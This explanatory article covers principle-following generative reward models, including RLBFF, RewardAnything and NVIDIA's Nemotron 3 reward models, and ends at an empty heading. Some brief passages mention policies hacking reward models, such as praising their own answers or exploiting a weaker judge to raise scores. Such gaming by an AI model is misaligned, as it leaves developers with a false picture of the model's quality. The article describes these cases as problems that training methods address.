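# Principle-following generative reward models: training AI behaviour on identity and safety with written criteria

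## What reward models do, and what a written principle adds

A reward model is a language model that scores the responses of another language model, called the policy, during training. The training reinforces the responses that score well. A principle-following generative reward model also takes in a written criterion, or principle. It writes out its reasoning about how well the responses meet the principle, then gives a score. Developers can use such a model to set how a chatbot behaves on a particular topic by writing down what they want. NVIDIA used one to train its model Nemotron 3 Super, as the company reports in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

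Suppose a user asks Nemotron 3 Super, "Are you ChatGPT?" One answer is "No, I'm Nemotron 3 Super, a language model developed by NVIDIA. How can I help?" Another is "Yes, I'm ChatGPT, a language model developed by OpenAI. How can I help?" Both are polite and to the point, but the second is false. A judge can't tell this from the wording alone, because the same words would be true if ChatGPT had produced them. To mark the answer down, the judge needs to be told which model is answering, since neither the question nor the answer contains that fact. It also needs to give that fact more weight than tone and fluency.

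A reward model trained on people's general preferences has no reliable way to know how a particular model should identify itself. A written criterion can provide this information: "The response must identify the model as Nemotron 3 Super or as a model that NVIDIA developed." The reward model can then judge two answers by checking them against the criterion. NVIDIA's training data pairs identity questions with a similar criterion.

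### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reward models do their work inside a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, divide into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a language model on example prompts and responses, which teaches it to follow instructions. Next they build the reward model. The fine-tuned model produces pairs of responses to many prompts, human annotators mark the response they prefer in each pair, and the reward model trains on those choices. In the last stage the policy trains on the reward model's scores, in a loop:

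1. The training program draws a prompt, such as "Are you ChatGPT?"
2. The policy produces one or more responses.
3. The reward model scores each response.
4. The program updates the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Annotators do not need to look at any response in this loop, so their judgment affects the policy only through what the reward model learned from their earlier choices. If the reward model gives the true and the false answer to the identity question the same score, the loop does not train the policy to favour the true one.

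The usual objective has a second term, which restrains the policy. Training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the fine-tuned model of the first stage, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy close to where it started. It does nothing to correct the scores themselves, so a reward model that rates the false answer slightly higher still pushes the policy towards it.

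### The Bradley-Terry formula

Annotators supply choices, while the loop needs numbers. The usual bridge between them is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

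Suppose a reward model scores the true answer to "Are you ChatGPT?" 1.2 and the false one 1.5. The gap is −0.3, so the formula predicts that people would choose the true answer with probability 0.43. If an annotator chose the true answer, the loss, −log P(the annotator's choice), is 0.85. Training reduces this loss by raising the true answer's score and lowering the false one's. Once the true answer leads by 2 points, the formula gives 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

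Developers typically build a reward model by taking a language model, removing the part that predicts the next word and attaching a layer that outputs one number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. The resulting scalar reward model takes a prompt and a response and produces a score in a single pass.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. If 10 were added to both, making them 11.2 and 11.5, the probability would still be 0.43. Every comparison in the training data is between two responses to the same prompt, so the model can add a different constant for each prompt without changing the loss. A good answer to a question about cooking might score −14.5 and a bad one −16.5, while both answers about identity score above zero. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses −14.5 as an example of a score that is meaningful only in comparison with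 other scores for the same prompt. A developer therefore cannot treat every response above a fixed score as acceptable.

Training can work around this. Mahan and colleagues recount that earlier RLHF work subtracted the score of a reference response to the same prompt, which cancels the constant. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that NVIDIA used, has a similar effect because it compares each response with others to the same prompt.

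A harder limitation is that preference data records which response an annotator chose, but not which quality decided the choice or how much that quality counted. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) identifies this as a source of error on individual cases, because the model has to infer the reason from patterns across similar examples. The reasons also vary widely between sources. Wang and colleagues observe that the most upvoted comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest, while on the mathematics section of StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, it tends to be the most correct. A reward model trained on a mixture of such choices learns a mixture of criteria, and nobody can see directly how much each one counts.

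Answers about a model's identity are especially hard for a reward model to learn to judge. Annotators who compare two anonymous answers may not know which model wrote either one, and a dataset that pools responses from several chatbots may well contain some where "I'm ChatGPT" was true. Enough comparisons of answers to the identity question could still teach a reward model to favour "I'm Nemotron 3 Super", but that preference would be tied to the name, and the next model in the series would need new comparisons.

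### Generative reward models and principles

A scalar model also outputs a score without an explanation. A generative reward model (GenRM) keeps the language model's ability to write. As *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes it, a GenRM first writes a critique of a response and then gives a score based on that critique. NVIDIA's researchers failed to train one from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model. They concluded that the approach needs a model that already reasons before it answers, and switched to one that does.

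The GenRM behind Nemotron 3 Super takes a conversation and two candidate responses to the user's last message, according to NVIDIA's model card, *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026). After reasoning, it gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first response is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). NVIDIA had already moved to GenRMs for the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano because, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), research showed that they generalise better than Bradley-Terry models to unfamiliar material. This lowers the risk of reward hacking, where a policy raises its score without doing what the designers wanted.

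However, written reasoning does not settle which quality should decide the choice between responses. Mahan and colleagues give an example where the user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response is "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. Their trained GenRM output reasoning that noted the first response's lack of detail, but chose it because the user had asked for two. Before that training, the same language model counted the longer list in the second response's favour. Both lines of reasoning are sensible under different assumptions about what the user wanted, and the input did not specify whether exactness or detail mattered more.

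That instruction is a principle, which Wang and colleagues define as a criterion that a response either satisfies or does not. It can be a single word, such as "clarity", or a full sentence like the one about Nemotron 3 Super. A principle-following GenRM takes the principle as an extra input and has learned to judge responses by whichever principle it receives, including those absent from its training.

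NVIDIA (2026) gives an example in the model card for a successor, the GenRM for its larger model Nemotron 3 Ultra. A user asks how the weather is in Los Angeles. One response says that the assistant cannot give the current weather because it has no access to real-time data. The other says that most days fall between 65 and 80 °F, with cooler evenings near the coast. A judge of general helpfulness could reasonably pick the second because it helps the user plan. The principle in the example requires a response to state that the assistant lacks real-time data, and only the first does. When a request contains no principle, the Ultra GenRM applies a general helpfulness principle, so the same model can judge responses by a specific principle or by general helpfulness.

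### Two independent distinctions

Whether a reward model follows principles doesn't depend on whether it writes out reasoning. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Principle (NVIDIA, 2025), for example, is a scalar model that follows principles. Its input is a conversation and a principle, with an instruction to answer only Yes or No to whether the response satisfies the principle. The reward is the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", computed without any written reasoning. In NVIDIA's example, the question is "What is 1+1?" and the principle is "correctness". The response "1+1=2" gets 4.875 and "1+1=3" gets −4.875.

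These numbers are easier to interpret than Bradley-Terry scores. Zero means Yes and No are equally likely, and 4.875 means the odds are about 130 to 1 for Yes. Alongside it, NVIDIA (2025) published a generative counterpart, Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle, which computes its reward in the same way but reasons in writing before answering Yes or No.

A scalar reward model trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss can also take a written principle as input. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers reward models for several kinds of media, trains one this way, adding an optional written statement of the user's preference to the input.

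| | Preference-only | Principle-following |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Takes a prompt and a response; returns a number | Takes a prompt, a response and a principle; returns a number |
| Generative | Takes a prompt and one or more responses; returns reasoning, then a verdict or score | Takes the same and a principle; returns reasoning about the principle, then a verdict or score |

The gain in the identity example comes from moving to the right-hand column of the table. Moving down the table lets the reward model reason through a difficult judgment, but if the input doesn't identify the model that is answering, the reward model may still be guessing, only with better arguments.

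### Origins

Researchers used written principles in this kind of training before reward models could take them as input. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) aimed to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. Their assistant produced two responses to each prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply. A separate feedback model was given the conversation, the two responses as options (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen. One principle began "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" and continued with an instruction to choose the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The probabilities that the feedback model assigned to (A) and (B) became the label. The team trained an ordinary preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness.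 During reinforcement learning, this preference model scored responses without a principle in its input, so changing a principle meant producing new labels and training a new preference model.

*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) moved the principles into the reward model's input. A language model first compared pairs of responses under each principle separately. Each training example then gave the reward model a random subset of the principles, some of them reversed into their opposites, and the label followed whichever principle separated the two responses most sharply. The reversals taught the reward model to act on the text of a principle, including prohibitions. The team could therefore change the principles during reinforcement learning while keeping the same reward model. In early runs, the policy had picked up habits that raised its score, such as praising its own answers and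 offering general advice instead of a solution, and the researchers wrote a principle against each habit. Building their assistant, Dromedary-2, required 31 principles and six worked examples from humans. It scored 7.4 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, against 6.9 for Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat-70b, which had used more than a million human preference labels. SALMON's reward model returned only a score, which makes it an early scalar model that followed principles.

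### NVIDIA's stated purpose

For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA again used a large GenRM to supply the scores for RLHF, as it had for Nano, but trained it to follow principles instead of using what it calls a "vanilla" GenRM. It started from Alibaba's open reasoning model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 and trained it on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, parts of a public collection of chatbot comparisons and some newer human preference data. NVIDIA used the GenRM throughout the main reinforcement learning stage, which also covered mathematics, coding and other tasks, and again in a separate RLHF stage at the end.

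According to *Nemotron 3 Super*, the company made the change because the principles let it guide the model's behaviour on "important domains like identity and safety related topics".

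## Training a reward model to apply a stated principle

To learn to apply a principle, a reward model needs examples that each contain a prompt, a response, a principle and a verdict on whether the response satisfies the principle. Ordinary preference data lacks the principle. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA found no dataset with all four parts, so they made one from written human feedback. They call their approach Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback (RLBFF). NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3 Super cites RLBFF as the precedent for that model's generative reward model (GenRM).

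### Extracting principles from human feedback

The training data came from HelpSteer3-Feedback, an open NVIDIA dataset with 40,821 samples. Each sample contains a prompt, sometimes with earlier turns of the conversation, and two responses. Up to three annotators commented on each response, each writing 50 to 250 words in English. More than 7,000 people in over 80 regions wrote these comments, which cover general questions, science, code and conversations in languages other than English.

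A comment of this length usually gives reasons, and a reason often contains both a criterion and a verdict. For example, one annotator wrote that a response correcting some faulty code solved the problem directly, gave the full corrected code and met the user's requirements, but needed an inline comment at the line it had changed. This comment yields the principles "follows the user's requirements" (verdict yes) and "includes inline comments" (verdict no).

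DeepSeek V3-0324, an open language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, extracted the principles for each comment, quoted the passage behind each one and answered yes, no or partially. The researchers gave it instructions without worked examples, because examples had heavily skewed the mix of principles in early trials.

The researchers asked for quotations because, in spot checks of an earlier version that did not require them, the model had frequently made up principles that the comment did not contain. They compared each quotation with the comment, using software that tolerates small differences in wording, and discarded the 2.2% of principles whose quotation did not plausibly come from the comment. They also removed "helpfulness", which made up 4.5% of the raw principles, because every comment opened by stating how helpful the response was and they regarded this as an overall grade,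 not a specific criterion.

Next they dropped the 13.8% of principles that the model had marked "partially". A comment rarely shows whether "partially" means 10% or 90%, and annotators differ in what they mean by words such as "slightly". The model had marked 64.6% of the remaining principles "yes" and 35.4% "no".

The last filter was far stricter, keeping a principle only if every other annotator of the response had raised a similar one. Annotators use different words for the same quality, such as "correctness" and "accuracy of information", so the researchers used an embedding model to turn each phrase into a vector. They then measured the cosine similarity of the vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower when the phrases have less in common. They required a similarity above 0.8, after spot checks showed that this threshold matched synonyms without requiring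 identical wording.

The process reduced about 1.2 million principles to roughly 100,000, and merging the three annotators' versions leaves 33,000. Each of these is a verdict on a particular response. They use only 1,414 different wordings, so each wording occurs about 23 times on average.

Wang and colleagues accepted the loss of many correct principles in exchange for fewer wrong ones. A threshold of 0.7 would have kept 95,000 principles and a threshold of 0.9 only 11,000, but reward models trained on either set did worse overall on both benchmarks compared. The filter, as they describe it, compares principles and not verdicts, so two annotators who both discuss clarity but disagree about whether the response is clear could both pass.

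### How reliable the extracted principles are

Three volunteers compared 126 randomly chosen extractions with the original comments and judged whether the principle and its verdict were faithful to what the annotator had written. The majority judged 112 of the 126 (88.9%) to be faithful. If the sample is typical, about one training example in nine attributes to an annotator something they did not express. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of faithful extractions is about 82% to 93%.

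The volunteers' agreement with each other had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.447, which the researchers call moderate. Kappa corrects for chance, so 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. The figure may make agreement look lower than it was, because kappa tends to be low when nearly all the answers are the same. For example, if each volunteer approved nine extractions in ten, any two would agree 82% of the time by chance alone, and a kappa of 0.447 would mean they actually agreed about 90% of the time.

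The check shows that DeepSeek's model mostly read the comments correctly, but not that the annotators were right about the responses. The consensus filter helps somewhat with annotator error, since one annotator's idiosyncratic complaint is unlikely to recur in two other comments.

The content of the surviving principles is a bigger concern for identity and safety. The most common principles are clarity, accuracy and relevance. More than half (55.0%) are a single word and another 35.2% are three words, such as "clarity of guidance". None has more than nine. NVIDIA's identity criterion, which requires a response to name Nemotron 3 Super or NVIDIA, has 18 words and includes a fact about the model that produced the response. A reward model trained only on this data has to generalise from principles like "clarity" to a quite different kind of instruction.

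The data is of little use for safety either. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which uses the same prompts and responses, reports filtering out potentially unsafe material, including harmful and illegal content. NVIDIA added safety preference data to the training mix for Super's GenRM.

### The reward formula

A reward model trained on these examples answers one question, whether the response satisfies the principle. Its score comes from how strongly it favours one answer over the other:

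reward = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

P(Yes) is the probability that the reward model assigns to "Yes" as its verdict. Suppose the principle is "clarity" and the model assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No". The natural logarithms are −0.105 and −2.303, and subtracting the second from the first gives a reward of about 2.2. If the probabilities were swapped, the reward would be about −2.2.

This formula turns a yes-or-no question into a continuous score. Suppose a policy produces four responses and the reward model would answer "Yes" to all of them. If "Yes" scored 1 and "No" scored 0, all four would tie, and GRPO would learn nothing from them because it relies on reward differences within the group. With the formula, "Yes" probabilities of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 give rewards of 1.4, 2.2, 2.9 and 4.6.

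The formula also magnifies differences in P(Yes) near 0 and 1. Raising P(Yes) from 0.50 to 0.59 adds 0.36 to the reward, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.4. Wang and colleagues ran a small simulation of the effect on GRPO, drawing 16 probabilities at a time, 10,000 times. Responses with a P(Yes) below 0.01 received 3.38 times the average weight in the update, compared with 1.88 times when the reward was simply P(Yes). Under the formula, clear successes and clear failures therefore affect the update more than borderline cases do.

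P(Yes) measures the reward model's confidence that a response passes, not how well it passes. A very concise answer will often get a higher P(Yes) than a fairly concise one because fewer annotators would dispute it, so here confidence is a good proxy for quality. But a reward model can also be confidently wrong, and the formula then gives its error extra weight.

The surplus of yes verdicts in the training data (64.6% to 35.4%) causes little trouble. A model trained on this data may lean towards "Yes" on everything, which adds roughly 0.6 to each reward, but GRPO subtracts the group's average, so a constant like this mostly disappears. The researchers also discarded about half of the examples to train a scalar version on balanced data, and it did no better overall.

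### A scalar version and a reasoning version

Wang and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model on the 33,000 examples. The scalar version, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Principle, gave "1+1=2" the score of 4.875 for correctness. They trained it from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with ordinary supervised learning. Each example includes the correct one-word answer, and training raises the probability the model assigns to it. The trained model produces its one-word answer in less than a tenth of a second per task.

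The reasoning version, a GenRM, started from Qwen3-32B, one of Alibaba's open models. Its judging instruction tells it to read the conversation, reason step by step with evidence from the text, and finish with the line "Final Judgment: Yes" or "Final Judgment: No". The dataset contains verdicts but no step-by-step reasoning for the model to imitate. The researchers therefore used GRPO, which lets the model try out its own reasoning and learn from the attempts that end well:

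1. The training program draws a conversation, a principle and the verdict extracted from the human comments.
2. The GenRM judges the example eight times, writing fresh reasoning each time.
3. The program reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at the end of each attempt and computes the difference of their logarithms.
4. GRPO makes the reasoning in the better-scoring attempts more likely and the reasoning in the others less likely.

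If an example's verdict is "No", step 3 presumably has to reverse the sign of the difference. Otherwise, training would push the GenRM to answer "Yes" to everything.

Suppose a response gets a historical date wrong and the principle is "accuracy of facts". In three of the eight attempts, the GenRM might check the date, find the mistake and end with a high probability for "No". In the other five, it might praise the fluent explanation and give "Yes" the higher probability. The update makes reasoning like that in the first three attempts more likely, so the GenRM can learn to check dates without anyone writing down that this is a good way to judge accuracy.

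Both versions take their score from the same two words, but with the GenRM, the probability of one of them may be missing. The software that runs it reports probabilities only for the 20 most likely words, and after long reasoning the rejected verdict may be too unlikely to be among them. The code that NVIDIA published with the GenRM uses a log-probability of −50 when the value is missing or lower than that, which keeps the reward finite.

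Reasoning takes a lot of compute. Training the GenRM took 512 node-hours on machines with eight H100 GPUs each, compared with 24 for the scalar version. The GenRM also takes more than ten seconds per task, at least a hundred times as long as the scalar version. A developer who has to score millions of responses may prefer the scalar model even if the GenRM handles difficult cases better.

### Ranked lists with labels from language models

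RLBFF extracts its principles from what people happened to write. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with 200 principles written by hand, then obtains judgments to fit them. The principles cover content, structure, tone, logic and style. One is to favour clear, concise language without jargon, and another is to encourage detailed responses with relevant examples. Because these are full instructions, they resemble NVIDIA's identity criterion more closely than "clarity" does, but like "clarity", they concern the quality of a text and not facts about the model that wrote it.

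The verdicts came from four language models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers describe the procedure in detail for RABench, a benchmark they built with 50 of the principles. Ten language models answered each prompt, with instructions to follow the principle. Each judge then scored every answer from 1 to 5 and ranked them all. An algorithm took the longest sequence of answers from one judge's ranking in which a set number of judges (three of the four, for example) agreed on the order of every pair, and dropped the answers on which the judges could not agree. Two people then checked each ranking, and the researchers kept only those that both accepted.

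The reward model, also called RewardAnything, takes a principle, a prompt and a list of responses. It writes out its reasoning, scores each response and ranks the list from best to worst. Like the RLBFF GenRM it trains with GRPO, but a ranked list can be partly right, so its reward is more elaborate:

reward = 0.15 × format + 0.85 × accuracy

The format part checks that the output contains reasoning, follows the required structure, scores most or all of the responses and does not contradict itself, for example by ranking a response first but giving it the lowest score. The accuracy part compares the output with the consensus. It penalises pairs in the wrong order, compares the overall spread of the scores, gives partial credit for close scores and measures how well the rankings agree.

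The penalty for reversing a pair of responses grows with the gap between their consensus scores. Yu and colleagues give the example of three responses with scores of 5, 2 and 1. Swapping the first two is a serious mistake because it ranks a poor response above a good one, while swapping the last two matters less because both are poor. This weighting suits training, where a reward model that always separates good responses from bad ones is more useful than one that sorts the bad ones perfectly.

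Other projects reused annotation criteria from existing datasets. R3 (2025) combined the criteria of more than ten datasets into rubrics and kept the datasets' existing labels. LMUnit (2024) used the criteria from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset and ten broad handwritten rubrics, and added fine-grained synthetic principles. Wang and colleagues, who summarise both methods, argue that their own principles are better grounded because each one comes from something a person wrote about a particular response.

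### The pairwise GenRMs of Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra

In its Nemotron 3 Super report, NVIDIA says it trained a principle-following GenRM "as in" a 2025 paper by Wang and others, which the reference list identifies as RLBFF. But according to the model card (NVIDIA, 2026), the GenRM that NVIDIA released for Super scores two responses and ranks them on a six-point scale, instead of answering "Yes" or "No" like the one in RLBFF.

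The card cites both RLBFF and *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which suggests that Super's GenRM combines the two. It uses the pairwise format of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which NVIDIA had already used for Nemotron 3 Nano, and judges by a stated principle, as in RLBFF. The judging instruction in NVIDIA's published training data for Super supports this reading, since it is to "evaluate both responses" by the listed criteria. Super's scores are not calculated as log P(Yes) − log P(No), although the RLBFF citation could suggest that they are.

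The six-point ranking comes from human annotators. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three to five people compared each pair of responses, chose among six options from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and explained their choice in a sentence or two. The researchers kept the three annotations that agreed most for each pair and excluded pairs on which even those three differed widely. The remaining annotations agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.890. This figure is not comparable with the 0.447 from the RLBFF check, because it measures agreement on a different task and was calculated after outliers were removed.

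The researchers left a pair out of reward model training if the three annotators' average rounded to a tie. The six-point scale also has no option for a tie, so a GenRM using it must rank one response above the other even when both satisfy the principle equally well, with no human data to guide it in such cases.

Training again uses GRPO. For Super's predecessor, *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports 128 prompts per batch, eight judgments per prompt, and one update per batch. The GenRM is rewarded for predicting the two individual scores and the ranking.

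*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a language model built with Indian languages in mind, gives a complete reward for a judge with the same kind of output. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) awards 4 points for ranking the correct response ahead. It then subtracts a penalty for inaccurate numbers:

1.2 · H₁.₅(ranking error) + 0.6 · [H₁(error in score 1) + H₁(error in score 2)]

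H is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. For an error d and a threshold δ, it equals d²/2 when |d| ≤ δ and δ(|d| − δ/2) otherwise.

On NVIDIA's scales, for example, the correct ranking might be 2 and the correct scores 4 and 2. A judgment with a ranking of 3 and scores of 4 and 3 picks the better response but is off by one on the ranking and the second score, so it earns 4 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 3.1. A judgment with a ranking of 4 and scores of 3 and 4 picks the wrong response, so it loses the 4 points and ends at −3.45. The program subtracts another half point if the ranking contradicts the scores, and it gives unreadable output −8, which is lower than any readable judgment can score. Finally, it adjusts the rewards for the balance of rankings in the batch.

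The penalty for inaccurate numbers also helps GRPO distinguish between judgments that pick the same side. In 78% of groups, every sampled judgment did so, which means they all gained or missed the 4 points together and would have had almost identical rewards without the penalty. The program also showed the judge each of the 262,834 training pairs in both orders, which discourages it from favouring a response because of its position.

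### Ultra's principle message and the weather example

For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA built a larger GenRM from an early version of Ultra. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explains that more capable policies were more likely to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, particularly a smaller or weaker one. NVIDIA trained the new GenRM by the same method as Super's, and it still produces the two scores and the ranking. The model's documentation shows how a developer supplies a principle.

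In the Los Angeles weather example from NVIDIA's (2026) model card, the request consists of the user's question, two responses and a message labelled "principle". The message begins with an instruction for the GenRM to assess both responses on each criterion separately and then form an overall judgment. It then gives the criterion, which is that the response should state that it doesn't have access to real-time data.

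The first response meets the criterion. The second gives typical temperatures, which a reader could mistake for today's forecast, and doesn't mention the limitation. A GenRM that applies the criterion strictly might score the responses 5 and 1 and give the pair a ranking of 1, meaning the first response is much better. These numbers are illustrative because the card shows only the request.

With several principles, the GenRM produces a triplet of two scores and a ranking for each principle, and then an overall triplet. Suppose a developer adds a second criterion, that the response should give the user useful information about the weather in Los Angeles. The second response is better on this criterion, so the two triplets might be 5, 1, 1 and 1, 5, 6. The judging instruction in the card does not specify which criterion matters more for the overall judgment. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*,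 only the overall scores serve as a reward in RLHF. The separate triplets make the GenRM evaluate the responses on every criterion and help a developer trace the overall judgment, but the GenRM determines how to weigh the criteria unless the developer specifies this in the instruction.

NVIDIA describes how it trained these GenRMs to compare responses more clearly than how it trained them to follow principles. The report on Super lists human preference datasets among the training data, and the card for Super's GenRM also mentions synthetic data, but neither explains how NVIDIA assigned principles to the response pairs. A preference label shows which response people preferred overall, and that response may be worse according to a particular principle, as in the weather example. NVIDIA must therefore have either obtained labels that depended on the principle or relied on the starting model's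 general ability to follow instructions.

| Reward model | Responses judged at once | Output | Source of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLBFF, scalar | One | Log-odds of Yes over No | Human comments, extracted by a language model |
| RLBFF, GenRM | One | Reasoning, then log-odds of Yes over No | Human comments, extracted by a language model |
| RewardAnything | A list | Reasoning, scores from 1 to 5 and a ranked list | Consensus of four language models |
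| Super's and Ultra's GenRMs | Two | Reasoning, two scores from 1 to 5 and a ranking from 1 to 6 | Human preferences and synthetic data |

### Choosing a format and a source of labels

A developer building such a reward model first has to decide how many responses it should judge at once. Judging them one at a time takes less compute than comparing them in pairs. *IRPM* notes that comparing every pair among 100 answers can take nearly 5,000 judgments. For the 16 responses per prompt that NVIDIA sampled in Super's main reinforcement learning stage, comparing every pair would take 120 judgments instead of 16. A model that sees only one response also can't have position bias. Wang and colleagues measured this bias in RewardAnything, which chose correctly in 77.1% of cases when the better response came first and in 65.1% when it came second.

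Judging responses in pairs has an advantage when the differences between them are small. Two refusals may both satisfy "the response declines politely", but a judge that reads them side by side can still notice that one lectures the user. Human preference data also comes mostly in pairs. *IRPM* combines the two formats by using pairs to train a GenRM that scores each response separately. The GenRM writes several evaluations of the preferred response and several of the rejected one, and training compares the scores across the two groups.

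Whether to use binary or graded verdicts depends on the principle. Whether a response names the right developer is close to a yes-or-no question, so a five-point scale would add little except room for disagreement. Conciseness is a matter of degree, but Wang and colleagues prefer binary verdicts even there, because people differ over what separates a 3 from a 4. They also point out that only 13.8% of principles were partly met. But these are the borderline cases, and removing them leaves the reward model no human verdicts on such cases to learn from. Safety has many borderline cases, such as a response that refuses the harmful half of a request and helps with the rest. A developer could use a graded scale for these, or split the principle into two that each have a clear answer.

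Labels from people are harder to get, but they don't depend on a language model's judgment of the response. RLBFF's verdicts reflect what annotators thought of real responses, with some errors from the extraction. But they cover only the criteria that annotators bring up unprompted, and few people reviewing a chatbot's answer about cooking will comment on whether it identified its developer. Language models can label responses against any principle a developer can write. A consensus of four models removes errors that only one of them makes, but not errors they share, such as a bias toward long answers.

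Synthetic labels carry little risk for identity. A developer can write one response that names the right model and another that names ChatGPT, and the principle determines which is better without human judgment. It is much harder to write responses so that everyone knows in advance whether a refusal was necessary, so human judgment is more valuable for safety, especially from annotators who know the intended policy.

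## Principle-following and preference-only reward models compared

In most benchmarks for reward models, each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and the reward model gets the item right if it scores the better response higher. Guessing gets about half the items right. The benchmarks differ in what makes one response better, and this determines how well a score measures the ability to follow a principle.

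### What the benchmarks measure

RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. NVIDIA (2025) counts 1,327 prompts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* explains that the benchmark's creators made the chat items by inserting an error into a GPT-4o response, sometimes by changing a single word. People then checked that the original was right and the altered version wrong. The benchmark also varies style. On easy items, the correct response is longer or has more formatting, such as headings and lists. On hard items, the wrong response has these features, so a reward model that favours long answers does well on easy items and badly on hard ones.

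JudgeBench has 350 pairs of responses to questions on general knowledge, logical reasoning, mathematics and coding, and the better response in each pair is the correct one. A judge that reads both responses together must choose correctly in both orders, so random guessing succeeds one time in four.

Because both benchmarks mostly test correctness, Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench to cover other qualities. The annotators who compared responses for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 had also marked specific faults, such as repetition or missing information. The researchers reworded these previously unreleased marks as seven principles: clarity, accuracy, relevance, avoiding repetition, replying in the right language, including the essential information and meeting every requirement in the prompt. They kept an item only if all three annotators agreed that one response satisfied the principle and the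 other did not. This left 487 items, none of them about identity or safety.

RABench, the benchmark from Yu and colleagues, has 1,002 ranked lists of responses, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. Its prompts come from RewardBench, an older benchmark on which the best models score above 95%. The two people who checked the rankings agreed on 89% of them, with a kappa of 0.57.

### The same data with and without principles

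Wang and colleagues compared their principle-following scalar model with a Bradley-Terry model trained from the same starting model on the same prompts and responses. The principle-following model scored higher on RM-Bench (83.6 to 78.5), JudgeBench (76.3 to 68.9) and PrincipleBench (91.6 to 89.5).

The lead on PrincipleBench is ten items out of 487, which could easily be chance. The lead on JudgeBench, 26 items out of 350, is more likely to be real.

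On RM-Bench, the Bradley-Terry model got 89.2% of the easy items right and 64.2% of the hard ones, a drop of 25 points. The principle-following model dropped by only 5 points, from 85.5% to 80.5%. It scored lower than the Bradley-Terry model on the easy items because it ignores length and formatting, which point to the correct response there. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) found the same reliance on surface features in a smaller Bradley-Terry model, whose scores correlated strongly with response length and to some extent with tone and flattery.

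However, the researchers helped the principle-following model by supplying a principle suited to each benchmark category, such as "correctness of answer" for mathematics. They also tested it with "accuracy of information" as the principle for every item, and trained another model that judged only whether a response was helpful. Comparing the four results shows how much each change contributed.

| Scalar model | RM-Bench | Hard items | Safety items | JudgeBench |
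|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 64.2 | 91.4 | 68.9 |
| Yes or No on helpfulness only | 79.9 | 72.2 | 92.7 | 71.4 |
| Trained on many principles, tested on "accuracy of information" | 81.9 | 79.6 | 92.2 | 70.9 |
| Trained on many principles, tested with one chosen per category | 83.6 | 80.5 | 96.9 | 76.3 |

The improvement on hard items hardly depends on choosing a principle for each category. With "accuracy of information" as the principle for every category, the model still scored 79.6, more than 15 points above the Bradley-Terry model. On JudgeBench, however, using this one principle removes most of the lead, leaving the model 2 points, or seven items, ahead.

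The gain on safety also depends on the choice of principle. RM-Bench has some safety prompts that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. The researchers used the principle "safety compliance" for the first group and "compliance with prompt instructions" for the second, which gave the reward model a strong hint about which response was better. To do the same in training, a developer would first have to sort the prompts into harmful and harmless, which is a large part of the problem. With a principle that gave no such hint, the safety score was 92.2, barely above the Bradley-Terry model's 91.4.

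Wang and colleagues say they used the principle that best described each category, but it is hard to see how "ethical compliance" best describes JudgeBench's logical reasoning questions. The model scored 74.5 on those questions with that principle and 69.4 with "accuracy of information". The researchers don't explain the choice, and they may have tried several principles and kept the one with the best score. Small changes in wording also mattered. On the knowledge questions, the model scored 74.0 with "accuracy" and 70.1 with "accuracy of information", which mean almost the same thing. If the researchers did choose wordings by their benchmark scores, a developer should expect a score below 76.3 from a principle written in advance.

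### How strong was the baseline?

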